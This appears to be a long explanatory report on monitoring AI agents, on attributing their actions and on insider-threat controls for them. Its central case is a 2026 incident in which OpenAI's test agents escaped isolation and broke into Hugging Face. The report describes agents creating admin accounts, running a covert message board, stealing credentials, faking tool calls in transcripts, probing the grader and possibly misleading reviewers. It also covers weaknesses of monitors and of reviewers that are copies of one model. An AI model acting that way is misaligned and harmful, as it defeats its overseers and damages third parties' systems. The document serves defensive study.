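Skynet raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold, which is set on the normal training runs to keep false alarms below 1%. It detected 89.4% of 808 abnormal runs from three public test collections and wrongly flagged 5 of 562 normal runs (0.89%). Checking a run took 0.08 seconds on average. Skynet caught only 57 of 77 indirect prompt injection cases (74%), because those runs look most like normal work. In a separate comparison, using one group instead of 150 cut detection from 95% to 66%, which shows that an agent's normal work can follow many different patterns.

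The main problem with this test is that the normal and abnormal runs came from different collections. The normal runs were text-based household tasks, science exercises and online shopping, while many of the attacks took place in other settings, so Skynet may partly have learned to recognise the setting. Zhang and colleagues don't report false alarms on normal runs from the attack collections, which would have shown whether it did.

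Skynet's perfect score on 200 ordinary failures, such as bad plans and misread results, adds to this doubt. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate graphical interfaces, also with a threshold set on successful runs. It caught only 42.3% of failures and raised false alarms on 6.6% of runs, though its median alarm came 31 steps before the end. The two systems faced different tasks, but a gap this large is hard to explain by better design alone.

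### One harmful session in 100,000

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, one session in 100,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 95% of harmful sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The detector would then raise about 100 false alerts a day and catch a harmful session about once every ten days.

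```
harmful sessions per day = 10,000 / 100,000  = 0.1
true alerts per day      = 0.1 × 0.95        = 0.095
false alerts per day     = 9,999.9 × 0.01    ≈ 100
share of true alerts     = 0.095 / 100.095   ≈ 0.1%
```

Analysts would see about 100 false alerts a day and one true alert about every ten days. At ten minutes per alert, checking them would take almost 17 hours a day. After a thousand false alerts, an analyst might well dismiss the true one. If the system ended every flagged session automatically, it would interrupt about 100 legitimate tasks a day.

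Catching all harmful sessions instead of 95% would barely change this. The false alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before half the alerts were true. The rates implied by the TraceAegis test would produce 330 to 700 false alerts a day. Skynet's rate of 0.89% would produce 89, but that rate comes from 5 errors in 562 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%, or 30 to 200 false alerts a day.

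The number of false alarms also depends on what the detector scores. If it scores each tool call separately, with a 1% false alarm rate per call and 12 calls per session, about 11% of harmless sessions will contain at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. That would be more than 1,100 sessions a day.

A second signal can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose the company also compares actions with the assigned task, and this check catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

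| When the company raises an alert | Harmful sessions caught | One true alert every | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score is high | 95% | 10.5 days | 100 |
| Either signal | 99.5% | 10.1 days | 199 |
| Both signals, if independent | 85.5% | 11.7 days | 1 |
| Both signals, if 30% of the score's false alarms also fail the task check | 85.5% | 11.7 days | 30 |

If an alert required two independent signals, analysts would see about 12 false alerts for each true one instead of about 1,050, but the company would miss 14.5% of harmful sessions instead of 5%. For actions the company can't undo, one signal should therefore be enough to pause the agent and ask a person.

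The last row shows how much the result depends on the checks being independent. During an emergency repair, the agent may read many unfamiliar services before anyone has opened a task for it, so both checks fail for the same innocent reason. Two reviewing models that read the same transcript will probably share some errors too. Asking the engineer through a channel the agent can't access is a more independent check, because her answer doesn't come from the agent's logs.

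The rate of one harmful session in 100,000 is an assumption and won't stay constant. If an attacker plants instructions in many tickets at once and one session in 1,000 becomes harmful, the same detector produces 9.5 true alerts a day alongside 100 false ones. Analysts may then need to investigate immediately the kind of alert they could reasonably have put at the bottom of the queue a week earlier.

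The company can also score fewer sessions. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 daily sessions have credentials that could do serious damage, and all the harmful sessions are among them. Scoring only those 200 with the first detector alone would produce about two false alerts a day and still catch 95% of the harmful sessions.

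## What did the records show when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's August incident report, an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, accounted for the rest.

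Both companies have described their records in detail, so the case gives a fairly good idea of what ordinary logs show about which agent acted, from where, when and why.

### A credential shared by design

OpenAI ran each test in its own container. The containers got software packages from an internal server. Many workloads shared a credential for that server by design, so its log alone couldn't show which agent had made a request. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its network controls were supposed to address.

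The credential also let agents leave files for one another. In May, one agent wrote a note on the server asking for a missing file, and others began to reply. They did this with the access that every agent needed to install packages, without exploiting a security flaw. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights on the server. OpenAI's event table lists two administrator accounts they created that evening, at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC.

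### Alerts in June and July

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search across machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were also using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but a port sweep may look like ordinary work in a test where agents are supposed to attack something.

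The run continued, and late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made the package server unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised package stores and changed settings. The account had existed for almost nine days. If anyone had listed the server's administrators after the port sweep, they would probably have found the account then.

OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July it rebuilt the server, blocked the flawed functions and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. OpenAI doesn't mention giving each workload its own credential instead. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's event table records anonymous access to the rebuilt server from 8 July, which gives an investigator even less information than a shared account name. That afternoon, agents started a new message board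 there.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. But the people who responded on 27 June had found it, and Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that another internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

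Its timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, when the break-in took place. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, describes OpenAI's model evaluation system as unmonitored by default. But the earlier alerts show that some network monitoring existed.

Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure by 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls from roles that belonged to the package server. This alert, which did not concern Hugging Face, finally led to the discovery. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets and created another administrator account. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 package stores that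 agents had used for messages.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data. The system flagged the break-in by correlating several signals, the approach that also did best in the false-alarm calculation above. Hugging Face hasn't published the system's false-alarm rate or the exact time of detection.

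Hugging Face followed on 27 July with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

Much of this evidence came from a code sandbox that a customer of a third company, Modal, had left open to the internet. The agents had taken over the sandbox and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from it. They matched the logged actions with shell commands and test submissions, then compared them with Hugging Face's own logs from its dataset-processing machines, its API and the affected pod.

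The responders first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack gives a total of 17,613 actions, but this counts only those the company could recover. It retrieved only some of the sandbox's logs and deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted commands. The total also includes preparations outside Hugging Face, and most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The total therefore does not measure how often the agents tried or succeeded.

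These records were good evidence of what happened inside Hugging Face, but not of who did it. On 16 July the company recognised an autonomous agent system working through many short-lived sandboxes, but it didn't know which model was behind it. Even the later timeline refers to "the agent", although about 700 agents took part. They worked through the same outside machine, so Hugging Face had no reliable way to count them.

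### The items that joined the evidence

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. Each company held evidence that the other lacked, and a threat-intelligence firm had some too. In *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, the firm says it had automatically copied files from two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen data.

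| Holder | Evidence | What it could not show alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts, the message board, the package server's storage, its own alerts | How Hugging Face's systems had handled the agents' requests |
| Hugging Face | Its platform logs, part of the outside sandbox's logs, the credentials it had replaced | Whose agents they were, and how many |
| Threat-intelligence firm | 510 files with upload times | Anything outside two repositories and a period of 8 hours 36 minutes |

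OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

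OpenAI put it more cautiously, saying that two of the credentials matched, so the incidents could be the same one. That match alone would not have been conclusive, because two attackers can steal the same credential. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account, and the three matches together make coincidence unlikely.

None of these items was part of a system for attribution. The joined log entry described earlier relies on a request number that both sides record, but agents that break into another company won't supply a genuine one, so investigators have to look for things the agents reused, such as keys, accounts and server names. They could find these sooner if companies exchanged hashes of stolen credentials after an incident. The hashes would reveal a match without revealing the credentials, as long as nobody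 could guess them.

### What METR and Redwood could establish

OpenAI also let outsiders examine some of its evidence. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI gave them.

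OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most entries were file fragments. After reassembling them, the reviewers counted more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

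From the transcripts, METR also concludes that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had believed that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents could already produce the right answers to their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. (As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built this check.) No log of requests at Hugging Face could have shown the agents' motive, because the requests would look much the same either way.

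The reviewers were less certain that their records were complete. To check, they picked 100 of the board's messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. From this, Redwood Research and METR estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity. However, OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could therefore be missing from the dataset, and a sample of the board's messages wouldn't reveal this.

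The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget, so the reviewers estimated them. Without exact times, it is harder to match an action in a transcript with an entry in Hugging Face's logs, particularly when hundreds of agents were trying similar things.

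At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, also contained tool calls that agents had faked, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases the reviewers found were all small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI means a narrower kind of manipulation.

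There was so much text that the reviewers had to rely on AI for most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and it made errors that they didn't notice for some time. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The reviewers also couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

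Their findings are strongest on how the agents communicated and what they were trying to do. They don't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it handled the alerts, what agents did in May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope. The history of the alerts therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped validate key findings.

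### Weekends and response times

According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the recovered actions took place on Saturday 11 July and 3,892 on Sunday 12 July. Those two days made up about 45% of the period but accounted for 66% of the actions.

According to METR, the peak occurred because OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July and many of them found the message board. Nothing in either company's account supports the more complicated explanation that an attacker waited for staff to leave the office.

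It is harder to tell whether the weekend slowed the defenders. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". Weekend alerts may therefore have taken longer before, but Hugging Face doesn't blame the weekend for any delay.

OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends as well. Staff responded to the first and decided to let the run continue, so a lack of staff can't explain that outcome. The alert on 19 July came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI doesn't say when a person first looked at it, so the five and a half hours before the first runs stopped could reflect a late start, a difficult investigation or both. Companies can avoid this uncertainty by recording when the system raised each serious alert, when a person opened it and when someone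 decided what to do.

### What each technique would probably have shown

Neither company has published a test of how the techniques in earlier sections would have performed, so the following is analysis based on the published records.

Separate identities would probably have helped most in June. If each workload had had its own credential, the package server's log could have shown which one obtained administrator rights on 26 June. Responders could then have cut off that workload, read its transcript, and counted the agents on the message board without tracing individual messages. Much of this benefit would have been lost once the agents could create accounts themselves. On 13 July, the agents also stole the server's signing key, which let them forge administrator credentials. At Hugging Face, the agents used real users' tokens, so the log entries would presumably have named those users even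 if OpenAI had given each agent its own identity.

**Protected logs** could have shown whether agents changed or deleted messages on the board, a question METR had to leave open. The reviewers saw agents try and saw no attempt succeed, but they couldn't rule out that one had. A tamper-evident copy on another system would have shown any later change. That system would have needed its own credentials, because the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included some for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. A hash chain would not have exposed the faked tool calls, because the false output would have entered the log as a normal entry. To detect those calls, an investigator would have to compare the transcript with a record of which programs ran, made by a sensor that the agent couldn't control.

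**Attestation** of the test machines would probably have shown nothing wrong at the start, because the agents were running on the model, harness and instructions that OpenAI had chosen. But agents installed additional programs on the package server while it was running. An attestation quote from the server would have revealed these programs only if the server measured them as it loaded them.

Attestation might have been more useful at Hugging Face. On 12 July, agents used a stolen key to connect the outside sandbox to the company's internal network. If the network had also required signed evidence that the connection came from a known machine, it would probably have blocked the sandbox. It would still have accepted connections from the Hugging Face machines where agents were already running commands.

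Evidence of **location** would have correctly shown OpenAI that the test machines were where it had put them, but it would have misled Hugging Face. The agents' requests reached Hugging Face through the outside sandbox and several public relay services, so looking up the addresses those requests came from would have led to uninvolved companies. Checking each sign-in against the places where Hugging Face runs its own software, as suggested earlier for agents, could have flagged a production credential used from outside, but not one that agents used from inside the company's machines.

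OpenAI's event table allows a rough test of **time limits** on credentials. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, agents first obtained confidential settings from a Hugging Face machine, and at 05:04 they posted live production credentials to the message board. A 15-minute token issued at 04:38 would have expired 11 minutes before the posting. But other agents repeated the theft, and each could have obtained a fresh token. Short lifetimes would have done more to slow the sharing of credentials than to stop an agent that still had access to the machine.

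Other credentials lasted far too long. Agents found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset, and on 9 July OpenAI's rebuilt package server issued anonymous tokens valid for a year. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. It recommends short-lived credentials, least privilege and closer monitoring of machine identities.

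**Behavioural alerts** partly worked at both companies. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the port sweep two weeks before the break-in, and the failure came afterwards, when the run was allowed to continue. More sophisticated baselines might not have helped much. Hundreds of agents were doing the same forbidden things at once, so each would have looked normal compared with the others, and a baseline drawn from ordinary sessions in a hacking test would already include a lot of hacking.

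A fixed rule that triggered an alert for every new administrator account on the package server would probably have been more useful. It could have triggered an alert at 20:28 on 26 June, before the port sweep and more than 14 days before agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's machines. No ExploitGym task requires such an account, so the rule would have produced few false alarms, and the meaning of an alert would have been harder to dispute.

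### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it is extending its monitoring to more of its research systems. It is establishing a common baseline for identity, network and administrative activity, adding sensors on individual machines, and placing decoys that no legitimate workload should touch. Automated probes will regularly test whether the controls still work.

The larger change is that OpenAI now uses AI to review the reasoning and actions of its most capable models during training and evaluation runs. It already reviewed its internal coding agents this way, but had focused less on research workloads such as ExploitGym. It aims to extend this monitoring to every workload in which a model has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

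OpenAI now also expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. If this rule had applied on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe, the on-call staff would have had to show that the port sweep was harmless to let the run continue. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page. Its published plan doesn't mention giving each agent a separate identity.

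OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is plausible because the new message board appeared on 8 July, about two and a half days before the first theft of data from Hugging Face, and many agents stated their intentions openly in their reasoning.

But this is OpenAI's own assessment, and METR's review didn't cover it. OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, which makes the same incident easier to find. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. With tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments, even a 1% rate per agent would produce hundreds of false alerts. Paging staff also doesn't ensure that they act. OpenAI's staff had the chance to act on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the evaluations continued.

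### The Services Australia case

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face nine days after the breach began, on the same day that it found the stolen credentials. It took much longer to notify the Australian government about the access in a separate case involving Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare payments. That access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it.

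Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and replaced credentials itself before OpenAI called. An organisation that hasn't noticed an agent's access has no reason to revoke the credentials until the agent's operator reports it, and logs with a short retention period may expire before anyone looks at them.

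## Which insider-threat methods made for staff work on agents?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were outside intruders there, but earlier, on OpenAI's package server, they were insiders misusing access that OpenAI had given them. Some security specialists now propose using on agents the methods that employers have used for decades to deal with insider threats from staff.

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) makes the most careful case for treating AI systems as potential insiders. Martin used to head the UK body that is now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on protecting themselves, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust through conduct that could cause harm, and extend the definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". An organisation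 trusts an entity by giving it access to things of value, such as data or infrastructure.

The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers have studied insiders since 2001, bases its definition of insider threat on access. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines the threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorised access to use it, maliciously or unintentionally, in a way that could harm the organisation. This definition is meant for people, but it is easier to apply to agents than one based on betrayal, because nobody has to establish what an agent intended when it followed an instruction hidden in a support ticket.

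### Eight points of comparison

Martin and Mercer took five characteristics from case histories of human insiders (the first five in the table) and added three more.

| Characteristic | Human insiders | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Some cause harm knowingly, others by mistake | Harm can come from the instructions, from the goal they set, or from behaviour nobody designed |
| External influence | A foreign state may recruit or coerce them | An attacker may plant instructions |
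| Covertness | The most capable may never be found | Speed and unfamiliar behaviour may make detection harder |
| Timing | Most turn after joining | The fault may exist before deployment or develop later |
| Access | Tends to grow over a career | Often large from the start, because companies use AI to process a lot of data |
| Vulnerability | Debt, pressure, deception | Manipulative text |
| Physicality | Can damage equipment or hurt people directly | Mostly limited to what software controls |
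| Accountability | Courts and employers can punish them | No agreement on who answers for the harm |

Employers can't rely on hiring checks alone, because an employee may become a threat after being hired. Martin and Mercer therefore divide security measures into those used before someone is trusted, such as vetting, those used while they are trusted, such as monitoring, and foundations that support both, such as governance and culture. They also describe "prompt-rot", a problem with no obvious human counterpart, in which well-meaning developers keep editing a deployed agent's instructions until it behaves in ways that nobody planned. Signed configurations would at least show who approved each edit.

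### Nine staff measures

| Measure | Assumption about staff | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Tests, repeated after every change | Partly |
| Least privilege | A job needs a known set of permissions | A separate role for each task | Yes |
| Separation of duties | Different people control different steps | Separate identities, credentials and owners | Yes, if the owners differ |
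| Two-person approval | Two people rarely make the same mistake | Approval by a person or a different model | Poorly between copies |
| Monitoring | Misconduct leaves traces | Full recording | Yes, but interpretation is harder |
| Colleagues' reports | People notice changes in one another | Reports from staff who use the agent | Partly |
| Deterrence | People fear detection and punishment | Sanctions on owners and suppliers | For owners, hardly for agents |
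| Leave and rotation | Hidden misconduct needs constant attention | A clean restart or a different model | Only if the replacement differs |
| Removal of access on departure | The employer can find all the access | Shutdown and withdrawal of credentials | Yes, and faster |

Insider-threat measures that limit what an identity can do carry over best to agents, because the API server rejects a forbidden deletion whether a person or an agent requests it. Measures that depend on fear, loyalty or someone new checking the work carry over less well. The CERT guide's 22 recommended practices divide similarly. Ten of them, from password management to preventing data theft, concern accounts, systems and data, and most companies could apply them to agents with few changes. Those on workplace conflict, stress and positive incentives were written for people.

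### From vetting to repeated testing

Before filling a sensitive post, an employer may check a candidate's identity documents, criminal record, work history and finances. Martin and Mercer concede that none of these checks has a direct equivalent for an AI, but they suggest some analogies. A model card, in which a developer describes a model and its test results, resembles a CV, and the place of training resembles a nationality. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, similar to criminal records. These analogies are fairly loose, because the seller usually writes the model card and one version's record may be a poor guide to the next version's conduct.

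Tests are a better substitute because a company can repeat them. A job candidate remembers the first interview, but a company can return an agent to the same starting state thousands of times. If 3,000 independent tests produce no harm, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate of harm under those conditions is below 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time:

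```
(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05
```

At 10,000 sessions a day, this still allows up to ten harmful sessions daily. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

An employer has to vet forty people separately, while one set of tests covers forty copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and tools. But if the tests miss a fault, all forty copies have it. The results also expire when the company changes the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this expiry in a design for a fictional robot maker, where each approval applies to one combination of model version, harness and permissions. After any change, the agent may only propose code until the new combination passes its checks.

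### Does an agent insider always pass its tests?

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect an "agentic insider", because such an agent behaves correctly under evaluation "by definition". Chu uses the term for an agent that acquired subtly wrong goals in training, without any outside attacker. The agent passes safety tests and works well under observation, but causes harm in situations the tests didn't cover.

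This argument is circular because it covers only the agents that pass as insiders, so it can't show how many harmful agents a given test would catch. Chu also cites experiments in which hidden misbehaviour survived safety training, but these show that it is hard to remove, not that it can't be detected. For hidden triggers, Chu even recommends examining the model's internal workings, which a developer could do before deployment. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during an evaluation in July 2026, when the model behind most of the activity was still unreleased.

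Testing does fail in some narrower cases. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when its input contains one particular 64-bit number. At a million tests per second, finding that number by chance would take almost 300,000 years on average. Running more tests of the same kind also doesn't help if the agent can tell tests from real work, because the calculation with 3,000 tests holds only if real sessions resemble the tests.

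Some faults also develop only after testing. Chu cites simulations in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though he or she treats that number as a rough estimate. Employers have the same problem with staff who become threats after joining. Chu is therefore right to recommend continuous monitoring after deployment, but testing beforehand is still worthwhile because it catches agents that already show faults.

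### Staff can hide their location too

Vetting should also establish who a new employee is and where they will work, but it sometimes fails to do either. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. According to the US Department of Justice, she kept company computers at her home, which made the companies think the work was being done in the United States.

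A location check on those computers would have correctly located the machines but not the workers. The landmark test in Dublin has the same weakness, since it locates a key but not necessarily the agent that uses it. We therefore shouldn't reject location evidence for agents merely because it has a weakness that checks on remote staff share.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the guide now covers remote work, which has blurred the line between physical and digital access control.

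An employer who has doubts about a remote worker can ask to meet in person. The closest equivalent for an agent is to inspect the machine it runs on, but the harness could start on a different machine an hour later.

### Permissions and duties

Least privilege is in some ways easier to apply to agents than to staff. Changing an engineer's permissions for every task would waste their time, but a harness can automatically request a new role for each task. Martin and Mercer warn that agents may still accumulate access, as employees do when they change jobs and keep their old permissions. An agent might also persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't finish the task otherwise. That claim will often be true, so the manager should check whether the task requires the access instead of treating every such request as an attack.

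Separation of duties means dividing a process so that nobody can complete it alone. In an accounts department, one clerk may add new suppliers while another approves payments. Similarly, the company could let the infrastructure agent change the checkout service while a second identity controls the logs and a third controls the access rules. The systems can enforce this as strictly for agents as for people.

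Duties that look separate in the access rules may not be separate in practice. If one engineer owns the agents for both duties, or one harness holds both credentials, a single person or compromised machine controls both duties. The company should separate the owners, credentials and machines as well as the account names. It should also prevent an agent from creating a second account and using it to perform the other duty.

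### Why a copy is a poor second approver

Two-person approval works because two people rarely make the same mistake, and because someone planning a fraud has to find an accomplice who won't talk. Neither reason applies to two copies of one model. A planted instruction that works on the first copy will probably work on the second, so both can approve a harmful change without communicating.

Suppose a reviewing agent misses 10% of harmful changes. A second reviewer that also misses 10%, but independently, would reduce the share that gets past both to 1%. Now suppose the second reviewer is a copy of the first, and 8% of harmful changes fool this model every time. Each copy also misses about 2.2% of the remaining changes at random, for a total of 10%. About 8% of harmful changes would then get past both copies.

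```
two independent reviewers:  0.10 × 0.10             =  1.0%
two copies:                 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.0217^2  ≈  8.0%
ten copies:                 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.0217^10 ≈  8.0%
```

The 8% figure is an assumption, but whatever the true value, adding copies removes only the random errors. Ten approvals from the same model would be hardly better than two, although they would look more convincing in a log.

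Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another's outputs. Chu notes that manipulative text may work on one family of models but fail on another. But models from different vendors may have learned from much of the same material and share some weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues point out that a company may assume its checking tools are diverse because it chose them for diversity, so they want to measure whether the tools miss the same things. The company could plant 200 harmful changes in a test environment and count how many get past both reviewers. If the reviewers were independent and each missed 10% of the changes, about two would get past both. With the copies in the example, about 16 would.

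For changes that affect safety, the design by Barrett and colleagues requires two people to review the agent's code, and neither can be the engineer who gave the agent the task. The reviewers don't see the agent's explanation at first, because a persuasive one could mislead them both. This keeps their judgements more independent, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently well-hidden fault would still get past two people.

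### Recording and reporting

Privacy law and concern for morale limit how much employers can record of what their staff do, and much of an employee's planning never appears on a screen. With an agent, the company can store every input, output and tool call, and later repeat the task from the same starting state.

Exabeam's *Modernizing the CERT Insider Threat Framework for the Agentic Enterprise* argues that CERT's guidance still applies because insider threats are "behavioral problems", and that companies should extend behaviour analytics to agents. Exabeam sells software for this purpose, and the paper includes no test results. In its example, an AI assistant reads more and more data outside its user's normal range over several weeks, partly after hours. For an agent that works around the clock, the growing access is a better warning sign than the time of day, although a new task or a model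 update could also cause it.

Employers also rely on colleagues to report concerns in confidence. People who work together for years may notice that someone has become angry or secretive, or has money troubles. The staff who use an agent are best placed to notice its odd behaviour. At OpenAI, one internal team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, weeks before the attack. Such reports help only if they reach someone with the authority to stop the agent, so a company should tell staff exactly where to send them.

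Agents could also report on one another. When Martin and Mercer wrote their paper in 2025, AI systems generally interacted with their users, not other AI systems. Since then, about 700 of OpenAI's agents have taken part in a single attack, so a company shouldn't count on one copy to report another. It is safer to use a reviewing model from a different developer that can't communicate with the agents it reviews.

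### Deterring owners

Sanctions deter people who have something to lose. An employee tempted to sell customer data has to consider the risk of dismissal or prison. An agent has no salary or career, and no court can imprison it. A warning about monitoring in its instructions may change what it does, as any input text may. But an agent that behaves well only when it detects monitoring could still cause harm when it detects none.

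The people responsible for agents do have jobs and reputations to protect. If the engineer who owns the infrastructure agent has to answer for its permissions, she has a reason to grant fewer. A supplier that could lose contracts has a reason to fix faults quickly. Martin and Mercer also want to deter outsiders by convincing them that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public.

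Sanctions on an agent's owner work only for things the owner controls. An engineer can't prevent a fault in another company's model, however severe the penalty. If she expects punishment for honest mistakes, she may also hesitate to report the first sign of trouble, when stopping the agent would do the most good.

Staff programmes use encouragement as well as threats. Gardner and colleagues recommend positive incentives, and report that insider misbehaviour is less common where employees feel their organisation supports them. This correlation doesn't show that the support prevents misbehaviour. Martin and Mercer speculate that telling a model it is a happy, loyal employee might make it more trustworthy. They don't report testing this, and a company shouldn't give an agent more access because of such a prompt.

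### Leave, rotation and shutdown

Some banks require staff in sensitive posts to take two consecutive weeks of leave. A colleague who takes over the work may then discover a fraud that needs daily attention. Moving people between posts has a similar effect.

Replacing one copy of the infrastructure agent with another achieves much less than having a colleague cover for an employee on leave, because the new copy has the same model and instructions and will probably overlook the same oddities. Restarting from a clean, signed configuration helps if the problem is in the agent's saved memory. To get a different view, the company could give a second model the same recorded tasks every week and compare the results. The first agent, unlike the employee, could keep working in the meantime.

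Agents are also easier to remove than employees. An employer who suspects an engineer usually has to investigate and follow employment law, and a contentious departure can itself increase the risk, which is why CISA's revised guide now covers such departures. A company can cut off an agent's access within seconds and restart the agent if the suspicion proves wrong. It can therefore act on much weaker evidence than it would need for a person, as long as false alarms don't stop too much legitimate work.

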